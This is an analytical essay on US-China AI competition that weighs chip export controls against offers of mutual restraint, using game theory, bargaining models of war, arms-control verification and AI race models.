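# Denying Rivals Advanced Technology or Offering Mutual Restraint in Great-Power AI Competition

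## What denial and restraint mean, and why rivals struggle to trust promises

The United States leads the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and China is its main competitor. A leading state can try to keep its rival behind through input denial, which means withholding the chips, chipmaking machines, trained models and know-how the rival needs to build advanced AI. It can also offer mutual restraint, which means slowing its own development on condition that the rival slows too. A government can attempt both, but each policy makes the other harder to carry out. A state that has just cut off its rival's chips will struggle to win the rival's trust, and any state that offers a pause will worry about what its rival does with the chips it already has.

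The United States began with denial. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) traces the policy from restrictions on single Chinese firms to the controls of October 2022, which cut China off from advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and then to further rounds in 2023 and 2024. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) write about artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They ask whether the US should pursue ASI alone or build a control regime that includes China.

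Washington has since loosened some of the chip rules, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats as a sign that the US has not consistently adopted a racing posture. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), most scholars decline to call the whole competition an arms race because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon. They do accept that the competition could include an arms race in military AI.

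### What a leader can withhold

Training and running an advanced model takes computing power, or compute, which comes mainly from AI chips in data centres. Compute is the easiest input to withhold because chips are physical goods that few firms can make. A leader can block the sale of chips to the follower (the state behind in AI capability), as well as the sale of chipmaking tools and the technical support that keeps those tools running. It can also bar its cloud companies from renting compute to the follower's firms, which could otherwise use chips abroad that they aren't allowed to import.

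Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has the file can run the model without repeating the training. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) describes how the US *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* of January 2025 covered weights as well as chips. The Commerce Department announced four months later that it would rescind the rule. Licensing can protect only weights that a developer keeps secret. *Who Does Withholding Delay* (2026) points out that chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained.

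Ideas leak most easily, through published papers, engineers who change employers, and the answers of public models, which a rival can use to train its own. Diffusion is the part of a follower's progress that comes from the leader's work. Input denial therefore limits a follower's computing far more than its knowledge. American policy both helps and hinders followers, since the government's AI Action Plan supports open-weight models, which anyone can download, while calling for tighter enforcement of compute controls.

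### Two meanings of denial

In strategic studies, "denial" has an older sense that the AI debate often mixes with the newer one. Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, distinguished two kinds of deterrence in a 1959 Princeton monograph and again in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Deterrence by denial discourages an act by convincing the rival that it would fail. Snyder had in mind an army able to block an attempt to seize territory. Deterrence by punishment relies instead on the threat of harming the rival afterwards, and the standard case was nuclear retaliation.

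Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, pairs this with a condition from another political scientist, Alexander George. Deterrence is likely to hold if the would-be aggressor believes that

p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

where p is the probability that the other side responds, C the aggressor's cost, R the damage it expects to suffer and B its gain if the attack succeeds. Take a gain of 10. If cost and damage come to 40, a probability just above 20 percent is enough to deter. If they come to 5, the probability has to exceed 67 percent. Punishment usually resembles the first case, terrible but doubtful, because carrying it out invites retaliation. Denial resembles the second: the attacker loses less but can be fairly sure of meeting resistance.

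Some AI strategists use denial in Snyder's sense. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a regime in which states deter any rival's bid for sole dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage the project. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the development of superintelligence, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that sabotage would probably only delay a project, and that delay is a weak deterrent when the prize is world dominance. In George's terms, B is so large that p must be close to certainty.

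A chip ban, by contrast, makes the follower less able to build advanced AI, whatever the follower wants. Snyder distinguished deterrence, which works on an enemy's intentions, from defence, which reduces the enemy's capability. In *Beyond deterrence*, Zilincik and Sweijs (2023) find the whole literature on denial muddled. The nearest military equivalent to a chip ban is what they call "capability elimination", which means preventing an adversary from having some form of military power at all. Their examples include the Allied sabotage of heavy-water plants that served the Nazi nuclear programme, a far more extreme measure than an export ban.

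A deterrent threat takes effect only if the follower does what the threat warns against. An export ban, by contrast, is already in force, and by default it stays in force however the follower behaves. The ban may also deter the follower by persuading it that catching up is hopeless. But it gives the follower no reason to cooperate by accepting limits on its AI unless the leader says what behaviour would end the ban.

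### What denial is for

Whether the leader can offer to lift its controls depends on why it is withholding technology. It may want a permanent lead. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US developer Anthropic, has written of using AI for "robust military superiority" and of an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman cite these phrases as the kind of language that gives Beijing and Moscow reason to fear for their security. A control with this purpose can never be lifted and has to keep working for as long as the rivalry lasts, which is hard to achieve. Even Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), who think the supply chain for the best AI hardware is very fragile, speak of blocking it for months or years in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

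A more modest aim is to gain time. The leader needs a gap only long enough for a specific purpose, such as making its systems safer or negotiating while it is still ahead. A one-year delay succeeds provided the leader uses the year that way and not just to develop AI faster.

The leader may also restrict access to technology to gain something it can trade. This works only if the leader is willing to lift the control and the follower believes that it is. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) discusses President Trump's December 2025 announcement that Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, could sell its H200 processors to China subject to a 25 percent fee. Washington is evidently willing to trade access, but in this case it did so for money rather than Chinese restraint.

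A ban looks the same to the trailing country whatever the motive behind it. American officials said that the October 2022 controls targeted China's military. The Commerce Department cited the use of supercomputers in designing nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen denied any wish to stifle China's economic modernisation. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, compares these statements with outside interpretations. One analyst thought the controls would "choke off China's access to the future of AI", and a semiconductor expert said that five years earlier such rules would have sounded like an act of war. A planner in Beijing does not need to decide who is right, because it is prudent to prepare for a permanent American lead if one is a serious possibility.

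### Ways of holding back

Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, compared three routes to restraint, using nineteenth- and twentieth-century arms races that did not end in war. In unilateral restraint, one state holds back without any matching obligation on the other, as when a state leading in AI cancels a large training run. In reciprocal restraint, which they call tacit bargaining, a state takes a step without a signed agreement and takes another only if the rival matches it. Negotiated restraint relies on an agreement that can specify what counts as a breach and who inspects.

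A rival can accept a unilateral concession without changing its own behaviour. Reciprocal steps limit the loss, but they depend on each side interpreting the other's actions correctly. Downs and colleagues warn that this can fail because of poor intelligence, misinterpretation, deliberate deception or weak control over one's own organisations. AI adds a further difficulty because a slowdown may not be deliberate. A Chinese laboratory may release a model late out of caution, or because of a technical failure or a shortage of chips. Withholding chips makes it harder for the leading country to tell whether its rival slowed down by choice.

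### Four games

Whether an offer of restraint can succeed also depends on how each side ranks the possible outcomes. Game theorists describe the main possibilities with small tables like those below, in which each side either holds back or races. A 4 marks a side's best outcome and a 1 its worst, and the leader's number comes first.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side most prefers to race while the other holds back. Both would rather hold back together than race together, but each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race.

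| Prisoner's dilemma | Follower holds back | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Leader races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

An offer of restraint achieves nothing here by itself, because the follower does best by racing even if it believes the offer. Input denial could change this. If a chip shortage made joint restraint worth more to the follower than racing while the leader held back, the follower would hold back as long as the leader did. But the leader would still do best by racing, perhaps more so with a weaker rival, and the follower, expecting this, would race too. Joint restraint therefore also requires reducing the leader's incentive to race.

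Repetition can make cooperation more attractive. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) notes that two states playing the game indefinitely face a problem much like the stag hunt, described next, because cheating now puts later cooperation at risk. Repetition helps little if one side believes that a single round, such as the race to build the first ASI, will settle the contest.

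The stag hunt comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag together or desert their posts to chase a rabbit. Every hunter's preferred outcome is that all of them cooperate. Swapping the ranking of each player's top two outcomes in a prisoner's dilemma produces a stag hunt, one of the transformations that Bruns (2018) maps.

| Stag hunt | Follower holds back | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
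| Leader holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Leader races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each side's better choice now depends on how likely it thinks the other is to hold back. If we treat the ranks as amounts and let q be the probability that the other side holds back, then holding back is worth 4q + (1 − q) and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q). Holding back is therefore better when q exceeds one half. That threshold would fall to one third if holding back while the other side races were worth 1.5 instead of 1, and rise to two thirds if it were worth 0.

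Jervis thought this fear of exploitation drives rivalry more than anything else. Input denial reduces the leader's fear, because the leader loses less if a rival without chips cheats, so it can offer restraint at less risk. Denial increases the follower's fear, because the follower loses more if the leader cheats, so it needs more persuading to accept. An offer of restraint has to raise q, and inspection can help by warning each side of cheating.

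Katzke and Futerman describe competition over ASI as a stag hunt, which they call a "trust dilemma". They accept the assumptions of those who want to race, chiefly that ASI would bring a decisive military advantage, but argue that under those assumptions a race risks great-power war, loss of control over the system, and an extreme concentration of power at home. Rational states would therefore prefer joint restraint. The argument is sound for governments that accept all three dangers. But a government that thinks it can win and stay in control will prefer racing while its rival holds back to joint restraint, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

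Babic and Wong also conclude that the competition is a stag hunt, but for a different reason. They argue that both countries gain from cooperation because one country's use of a model does not use it up for others. This argument is convincing for commerce but much less so for military uses, where a capability is valuable partly because the rival lacks it.

In chicken the joint race is the worst outcome for both sides, say because it ends in war.

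| Chicken | Follower holds back | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader holds back | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Leader races | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In a game of chicken, the best reply to a rival who races is to give way, so each side tries to look immovable. Offering restraint unconditionally is a mistake because it invites the other side to race. The offer needs a believable threat to race in return. Denial would have to reduce what the follower gains by racing alone until joint restraint looked better. Jervis warns that if a state cannot make mutual non-cooperation the other side's worst outcome, coercion is likely to fail at first and be dangerous later, because the other side becomes convinced that it faces an aggressor. This warning applies well to chip bans. Downs and colleagues consider chicken too unstable to describe an arms race, in which both sides keep defecting for years.

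In deadlock both sides prefer the joint race to joint restraint.

| Deadlock | Follower holds back | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader holds back | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| Leader races | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

A leader sure of victory may see things this way, and so may a follower for whom a freeze means permanent second place. Denial can slow the follower, but it will not produce agreement. An offer would have to make joint restraint more attractive, for instance by including chips or a share of the benefits from AI. Jervis considered such concessions worthwhile even when only the other side gains, as long as they do not make that side better able to threaten the giver, but this condition is hard to meet with AI chips.

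The payoff tables are crude. Wagner argued in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict. The tables also assume that both players rank the outcomes the same way, but the leading state may well have deadlock preferences while the state behind it has stag hunt preferences.

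### The security dilemma and the commitment problem

States often cannot tell what their rivals intend, and their own precautions make it harder. In what Jervis called the security dilemma, many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer "decrease the security of others". Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also seize German trade and colonies, whether or not Britain intended to.

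AI is prone to this dilemma because hospitals and armies can use the same chips. Kot argues that a rival's political system matters as much as the hardware. From the 1990s, the US approved exports to China for civilian use and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen the Chinese military. As Chinese firms, the state and the army became more closely tied, American officials found it harder to separate civilian from military use and began restricting exports to the whole country. Kot acknowledges that the argument rests on a single case, but it explains how each government could see its own measures as defensive and the other's as an attack.

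Misreading a rival's intentions makes mistrust worse. A government that thinks its own peaceful intentions are obvious will treat any objection as proof of hostile intent. During the 1949 hearings on the NATO treaty, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson answered potential objectors by quoting the proverb "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". Jervis also describes the opposite error, in which Britain in the 1930s was so alert to the security dilemma that it mistook Hitler for an insecure statesman with limited grievances.

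The commitment problem would remain even if both sides understood each other perfectly. A deal that both prefer fails because one of them will later have reason to break it and cannot bind itself not to. Suppose the US offers chips in return for Chinese limits on training. If the US delivers the chips first, China can then drop the limits. If China adopts the limits first, the US can withhold the chips and keep a longer lead. Both governments may be sincere when they sign. States "cannot guarantee that they will adhere to their promises" (Oye 1985, *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*) because no authority stands above them, and Jervis adds that leaders cannot bind their successors. Hendrycks and Khoja apply the point to superintelligence, arguing that an American promise to use it only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

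Bargaining theorists use formal models to show how shifts in power make promises hard to trust. Jervis takes a partial remedy from the economist Thomas Schelling, which is to break a large exchange into many small ones. Each side can then check the other's conduct before continuing, and loses little if the other cheats. Rivals could exchange chips for limits on AI this way, one shipment at a time, unless a single step would give one side a lead that the other could not overcome.

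## Bargaining theory on shifting power, secret cheating and signals of good faith

War destroys part of what the sides are fighting over, so there should always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1. The first would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would cost each side 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.5 to the first state and 0.3 to the second, so both gain from any peaceful division that gives the first between 0.5 and 0.7.

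One obstacle to such a settlement is private information. Each state knows more than its rival about its own strength and resolve, and has reason to misrepresent both. Before their war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence but no good way to share it, because Russia would not have believed a simple announcement and revealing the war plan could have made it fail. In one of Fearon's models, letting a state make any statement it likes before the bargaining changes neither the rival's demand nor the risk of war. A government with a secret AI capability would be in Japan's position, since a convincing demonstration might show the rival what to copy or how to defend itself.

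The other obstacle is the commitment problem. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses it to explain wars that better information would not have prevented. One example is Britain in the 1930s, which made concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted and turned towards war as it found out. Powell also applies the idea to prizes that only one side can hold, which is how some people think of superintelligence. Two states could avoid the destruction of war by drawing lots for such a prize, with the same odds as if they fought, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result.

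### When a shift in power rules out peace

The commitment problem is most severe when one state is about to become weaker. Let p be that state's chance of winning a war today, and suppose the chance will fall by D next period and then stay there. N periods remain, counting the present one, and each is worth 1. The winner of a war keeps everything from then on. Fighting costs c, whether it happens now or next period. Fighting now is worth

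pN − c

If the declining state waits, the most its rival can give it in the present period is the whole prize, worth 1. From the next period on, the rival is stronger and sets the terms. It will offer only as much as the declining state could then get by fighting, so waiting is worth at most

1 + (p − D)(N − 1) − c

Peace is possible only if waiting is worth at least as much as fighting. The cost c appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

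(N − 1)D ≤ 1 − p

The left side is what the declining state loses in later periods because its odds have worsened. The right side is the most it can gain in the present period by accepting a generous offer instead of fighting.

In an example with five periods and a fall of 0.2 in p, a leader with p = 0.6 whose rival is catching up stands to lose 0.8 by waiting and can gain at most 0.4, so it fails the test. Fighting is worth 3 − c and waiting is worth 2.6 − c. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for the US or China. The follower would promise moderation in return for being left alone, but it will have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger.

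Input denial can remove this reason for the leader to strike and give the follower one. If denial reverses the trend, the follower's odds are now about to fall. With p = 0.4, the follower stands to lose 0.8 by waiting and can gain at most 0.6. Fighting is worth 2 − c to the follower and waiting is worth 1.8 − c, so the follower fails the test too.

Research on trade and war supports the second half of that conclusion. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, argue that a powerful state may hold back a weaker state's economy because it fears that state's growth. If the constraint is severe enough, the weaker state may choose war despite its poor odds. Bonfatti and O'Rourke find that dependence on strategic imports can lead a follower to attack when a rival could blockade it. Japan in 1941 is the obvious comparison. In their account the follower may attack before any blockade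 begins, so the possibility of tighter chip controls might be enough to alarm it.

The speed at which power shifts matters a great deal. In the example, the leader would tolerate a fall of up to 0.1 and the follower a fall of up to 0.15. Denial is compatible with peace if it only slows the follower's rise or weakens the follower gradually. Restraint helps in the same way, by making D smaller. Fearon points out that a rising state can have an incentive to limit its own new strength, because doing so may save it from attack. A follower that cut its expected gain from 0.2 to 0.1 would just satisfy the leader in the example. But neither government can observe D, and a cautious one will assume it is high.

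Fearon's own version has no last period. The declining state attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is the weight that both states give to the next period relative to the present one. Neither state misunderstands the other here. Nor does the declining state have to expect an attack. It fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. In 1914 German leaders worried about Russia's growing army, and a Russian promise to stay moderate in the Balkans would have been impossible to enforce. Fearon does not think this fear produced the war on its own, only that it made Berlin more willing to risk one.

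### What war costs and what a strike would achieve

The cost of war dropped out of the simple test because the rival set the terms and kept everything that peace saved. In Powell's version the declining state makes the offers and keeps the savings itself. It fights only if the shift in power is larger than the amount that peace saves. If war would destroy a fraction d of the prize and both states care enough about the future, fighting starts when

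D(1 − d) > d

With D = 0.2, that happens only if war would destroy less than a sixth of what is at stake. Even in the simple version, a very high cost of war prevents fighting, because a state that would lose by fighting next period can still accept whatever its rival offers. In the example, where the total prize is 5, the follower prefers peace once c reaches 1 and the leader once c reaches 2. A nuclear war would cost far more than that. But governments may not count the whole cost. Powell shows that a ruling faction can prefer a war that leaves both countries worse off if fighting improves its own chance of staying in power.

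Attacks that seem to carry little risk for the attacker are a greater danger. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a rival might strike American data centres and chip plants with cyber or conventional weapons, hoping that the war would stay limited. The advantage of surprise would make such a strike more tempting. Fearon shows that no settlement is stable if the advantage of attacking over being attacked exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. For example, if a state wins with probability 0.7 when it strikes first and 0.4 when it is struck first, peace is unstable when combined costs are below 0.3 of the value of what is in dispute. Fearon doubts that this has caused many wars by itself, since even the leaders of July 1914, who believed strongly in the offensive, did not reason this way. However, the forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two obstacles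 to AI and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

*The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007) objects that the theory does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. The simple test assumes that the winner keeps everything for good. But destroying a data centre leaves the rival with its engineers and their knowledge, so the attacker might have to strike again a few years later. That makes a strike less attractive for both leader and follower than the inequality suggests.

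Powell describes another motive for war that does not depend on a sudden shift in power. A state may fight because deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. President Eisenhower wrote in 1953 that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. Export controls are much cheaper than a nuclear arsenal, so this motive is probably weak for a leading state that relies on them alone. It would grow stronger if technology got past the controls and the state had to add military spending to keep its lead.

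### Concessions that strengthen the rival

Another difficulty with selling chips to the follower in return for limits on AI is that the chips improve the follower's position in the next negotiation. Finland faced this problem in 1939, when Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland. Finland refused, and the Winter War followed. One of its main reasons for refusing was that it could not trust Stalin not to use the islands to press for more.

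Powell discusses a later model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that also brings military strength. They never fight as long as each small transfer changes their chances of victory only slightly. Fighting can break out when a single transfer, such as a mountain pass, makes a state's chance of victory jump. In Powell's modified version, that jump has to be at least d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the prize that war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the jump has to be at least 0.25.

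This result supports Schelling's advice to break a large exchange into small ones, but peace lasts in the model because one state keeps conceding. It does so because each new demand leaves it just as well off as fighting would. Selling chips in small batches would protect the leader's position only if the buyer accepted a matching limit in return for each batch.

### Inspections that reveal too much

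A limit on AI is worth little to either side unless it can detect cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals do not simply let each other look. In their model one state could arm in secret and the other monitors it. Let λ be the chance that a secret effort succeeds within a period, and τ the chance that monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded. The effort costs k. Success brings a gain of G compared with being punished, and S is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving out the discounting of future periods, the first state complies if

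[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, either because monitoring catches the effort or because the new weapon appears. Suppose λ and k are both 0.2, S is 1 and G is 4. Monitoring then has to catch at least half of all unfinished efforts, or at least three quarters if G rises to 5. A breakout that promised lasting military superiority would require even better monitoring.

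Satellites and spies are sometimes enough to check compliance with an arms deal. Between the world wars, the great powers could limit battleships without inspectors because a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide. Where such methods fall short, the state that could cheat has to let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman find that a deal would always be possible if inspectors learned only whether the state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. With good enough inspection, a state that cheated would gain no more than it could by arming openly without a deal, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both states can arm.

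Real inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct United Nations inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington would have shown it how to reach him. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons. In the talks that led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them at its own sites. The two sides agreed after negotiators found narrower methods, including a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones.

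Inspectors in a data centre might learn how a rival trains its models or where its systems are vulnerable to sabotage. The Iraqi case suggests that a country being denied technology would be less willing to accept such visits. A follower under chip controls has reason to hide its suppliers and workarounds, because the leader would use that information to tighten the controls. Mutual restraint with inspections is therefore more likely if the leader has stopped tightening its controls, or if a neutral body carries out the inspections and reports only on compliance. That body would also have to keep out spies, since the CIA reportedly penetrated the inspection teams in Iraq.

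Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the wider economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. This seems doubtful while companies train their most capable models in the same kind of data centre that serves their customers. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the general dilemma that states want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. Interwar governments gave up on limiting air forces partly because a factory that built commercial aircraft could quickly switch to bombers. AI seems closer to aircraft than to battleships in how easily civilian facilities can switch to military use.

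Coe and Vaynman also assume that a state which detects cheating will respond. A study from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to challenge violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process (NIPP, 2026). If so, even perfect monitoring would fail to deter. Time is a further constraint. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an AI pause that holds only while each side's response window is long enough, though the model leaves out the risk that inspectors learn secrets. Domestic politics may matter too. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), finds that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible.

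### Paying a rival not to build

Some states have given up nuclear programmes in return for concessions. *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel, 2019) explains why such bargains can last even though the recipient could accept the concessions and build a weapon anyway. Suppose a follower receives 0.3 of some disputed benefit each period and would receive 0.5 if it had the weapon. Building it costs the equivalent of 0.1 per period, which would leave the follower with 0.4. If the leader offers 0.45, the follower is better off not building, and the leader keeps 0.55 instead of 0.5. If the leader stops making concessions, the follower will build and both will be worse off, so each has a reason to keep the agreement.

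The bargain works only when building is neither too expensive nor too tempting. If building cost more than 0.2 per period, the follower would not build and the leader would not need to pay. If it were cheap and brought a very large gain, the leader could credibly threaten war, and the follower would have to hold back without being paid. *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, points out that a state can therefore be better off when the weapon is harder to build. The post counts Libya, South Korea and Australia among the cases where such bargains succeeded.

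This is a good theoretical argument for combining denial with an offer. Chip controls could make catching up expensive enough that the follower would accept compensation, but leave it feasible enough that the leader would still want to pay. Inspections can also help. In another post on Duck of Minerva, Spaniel argues that they raise the cost of building, which makes it more credible when a state promises not to build.

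Denial can also encourage a rival to build. In the abstract of a 2016 Stanford talk, *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, Spaniel gives two main reasons why states build weapons when a bargain is available. One is that they expect to lose the ability to build later. The other is that their rival is uncertain about what they can do or have already done, and so may offer too little. Controls that tighten every year give a follower the first reason, because it has to use its access to chips before losing it. Uncertainty about smuggled chips and hidden data centres could supply the second. Bas and Coe find, in a model of preventive war summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, that measures meant to delay a nuclear programme may encourage states to start one. This is probably because a rival with more time to watch has less reason to attack early, which makes starting safer.

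Spaniel's bargain is harder to apply to AI for two reasons. His basic model assumes that nobody can build in secret, which is harder to guarantee with AI. It also treats the weapon as an expense, whereas advanced AI may earn money from its civilian uses. A follower that profits from AI would need much larger compensation, and the leader might prefer to pay nothing and race. The bargain looks more practical for a narrower goal, such as limiting the largest training runs. Market access would also be a better payment than chips, because chips would make it cheaper for the follower to build AI.

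### Costly signals

All these bargains are easier to reach if each government believes that the other would rather cooperate than win. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to build that belief without a treaty. A state announces a modest concession, carries it out on schedule and invites its rival to respond in kind. It continues for a while even if the rival doesn't respond, but always keeps enough strength to defend itself. If the rival reciprocates, the state takes larger steps. Osgood called the method graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT.

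Andrew Kydd, a political scientist, later used game theory to work out when such gestures should be convincing. *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) defines a trustworthy state as one that prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting its rival, as in a stag hunt. An untrustworthy state prefers exploitation, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but wants to appear trustworthy. A gesture distinguishes the two if it requires a sacrifice too large for an untrustworthy state to accept but small enough for a trustworthy one.

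A small example shows how narrow that range can be. Suppose two rivals play twice, with a share w of the total stakes in the first round and the rest in the second. Each sees a 25 percent chance that the other is trustworthy. A trustworthy state holds back in the first round, and does so again only if the other did too. Using the ranks from the earlier payoff tables as amounts, a trustworthy state gets 2.5 − 0.75w by holding back first and 2 + 0.25w by racing, so it is willing to hold back if w is no more than a half. An untrustworthy state gets 2 + 0.5w by racing from the start and 2.5 − w by holding back once and then racing, so it races from the start if w is more than a third. The first round must therefore put between a third and a half of the total stakes at risk.

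Schelling's small instalments limit what a state can lose to a cheat, but they reveal little about who intends to cheat, because a cheat can also make small concessions with little sacrifice. Osgood's sequence of growing steps is a compromise, since the later concessions can provide evidence that the early ones do not.

When denial leaves a rival with few chips, the leader risks little by pausing for six months, so pausing is weak evidence of good faith. Lifting a chip control is stronger evidence because a government bent on a permanent lead would be reluctant to do it. But it is much weaker evidence if the government has another reason to lift the control, such as the fee on H200 sales. Denial also makes the follower more afraid of being cheated, so the leader has reason to go first, with a step that would hurt the leader if the follower took advantage of it.

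Kydd's account of uncertainty about motives also helps explain why states might fail to cooperate if AI competition is a stag hunt, as some claim. Fearon thinks it far-fetched that two states would fail to cooperate if coordination were their only problem, because they could simply talk. Talk is not enough when a state that was only pretending to want cooperation would say the same things. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma is therefore hard to escape mainly if each government suspects that the other would rather exploit its restraint than match it.

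Even a sincere offer of restraint can have mixed motives. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes agreements that aim at disarmament, stability or advantage, and shows that the Nixon administration pursued several of these aims at once in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. A rival that notices the search for advantage may discount the goodwill. NIPP goes further and doubts that hostile states will ever limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals. Kydd's model allows for such states. A well-chosen gesture would expose them when they failed to match it, but the state that made the gesture would still bear the loss.

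Showing good faith does not address the commitment problem either, because even a sincere government may have reason to break its promises once the balance of power shifts. A gesture can help only if it affects that balance. Dismantling a data centre would do more than cancelling a training run, which a government could restart within days if it changed its mind.

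## Models of AI races and when holding back pays

Bargaining theory treats a new weapon as extra power for whoever gets it. Models of AI races add the possibility that advanced AI goes wrong in a way that harms every country, including the one that built it. In these models, each competitor can develop faster, which improves its chance of winning, or take more care, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe for everyone. The models help to show when a government that cares only about its own country would hold back, and when it would race even though it expects the race to end badly.

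### Cutting corners to stay ahead

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out a model that much later work extends. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and μ and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so at e = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

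Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore raise its safety level to

s = Δ/e

The leader can raise its safety level to Δ/e, the gap between the rivals divided by their enmity (or to 1, if Δ is larger than e), before the follower has a reason to overtake. With a gap of 0.4 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Either doubling the gap or halving the enmity cuts that chance to 20 percent. Denying a rival inputs widens the gap, but part of the benefit is lost if it also makes the rivals more hostile.

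Knowing more about rivals can raise the risk of disaster. For two teams with enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 4, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows even its own capability, 8 percent if each knows only its own, and 23 percent if each knows both. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When both capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever the follower is close behind, which happens more often than both teams being weak. Knowing both capabilities can be safer than knowing only one's own when enmity is low and capability matters less. With enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 56 percent when teams know only their own capability and 42 percent when they know both.

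In this model the slightest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. If k₁ and k₂ are the two states' scores, the first state wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−m(k₁ − k₂)])

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when m is 1 and an 88 percent chance when m is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because each cut corner buys a larger improvement in the odds. Luck also changes the value of openness. In their main numerical example, public capabilities are safer than secret ones until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous beyond that. Openness would therefore help most in early research, when nobody is sure what works, and do most harm near the finish.

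The historical examples are less rigorous than the mathematics. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961, when the United States learned of its mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This is good evidence that a state can race because it wrongly thinks it is behind. It is much weaker evidence about safety, since the main result was a larger arsenal rather than a less carefully built one.

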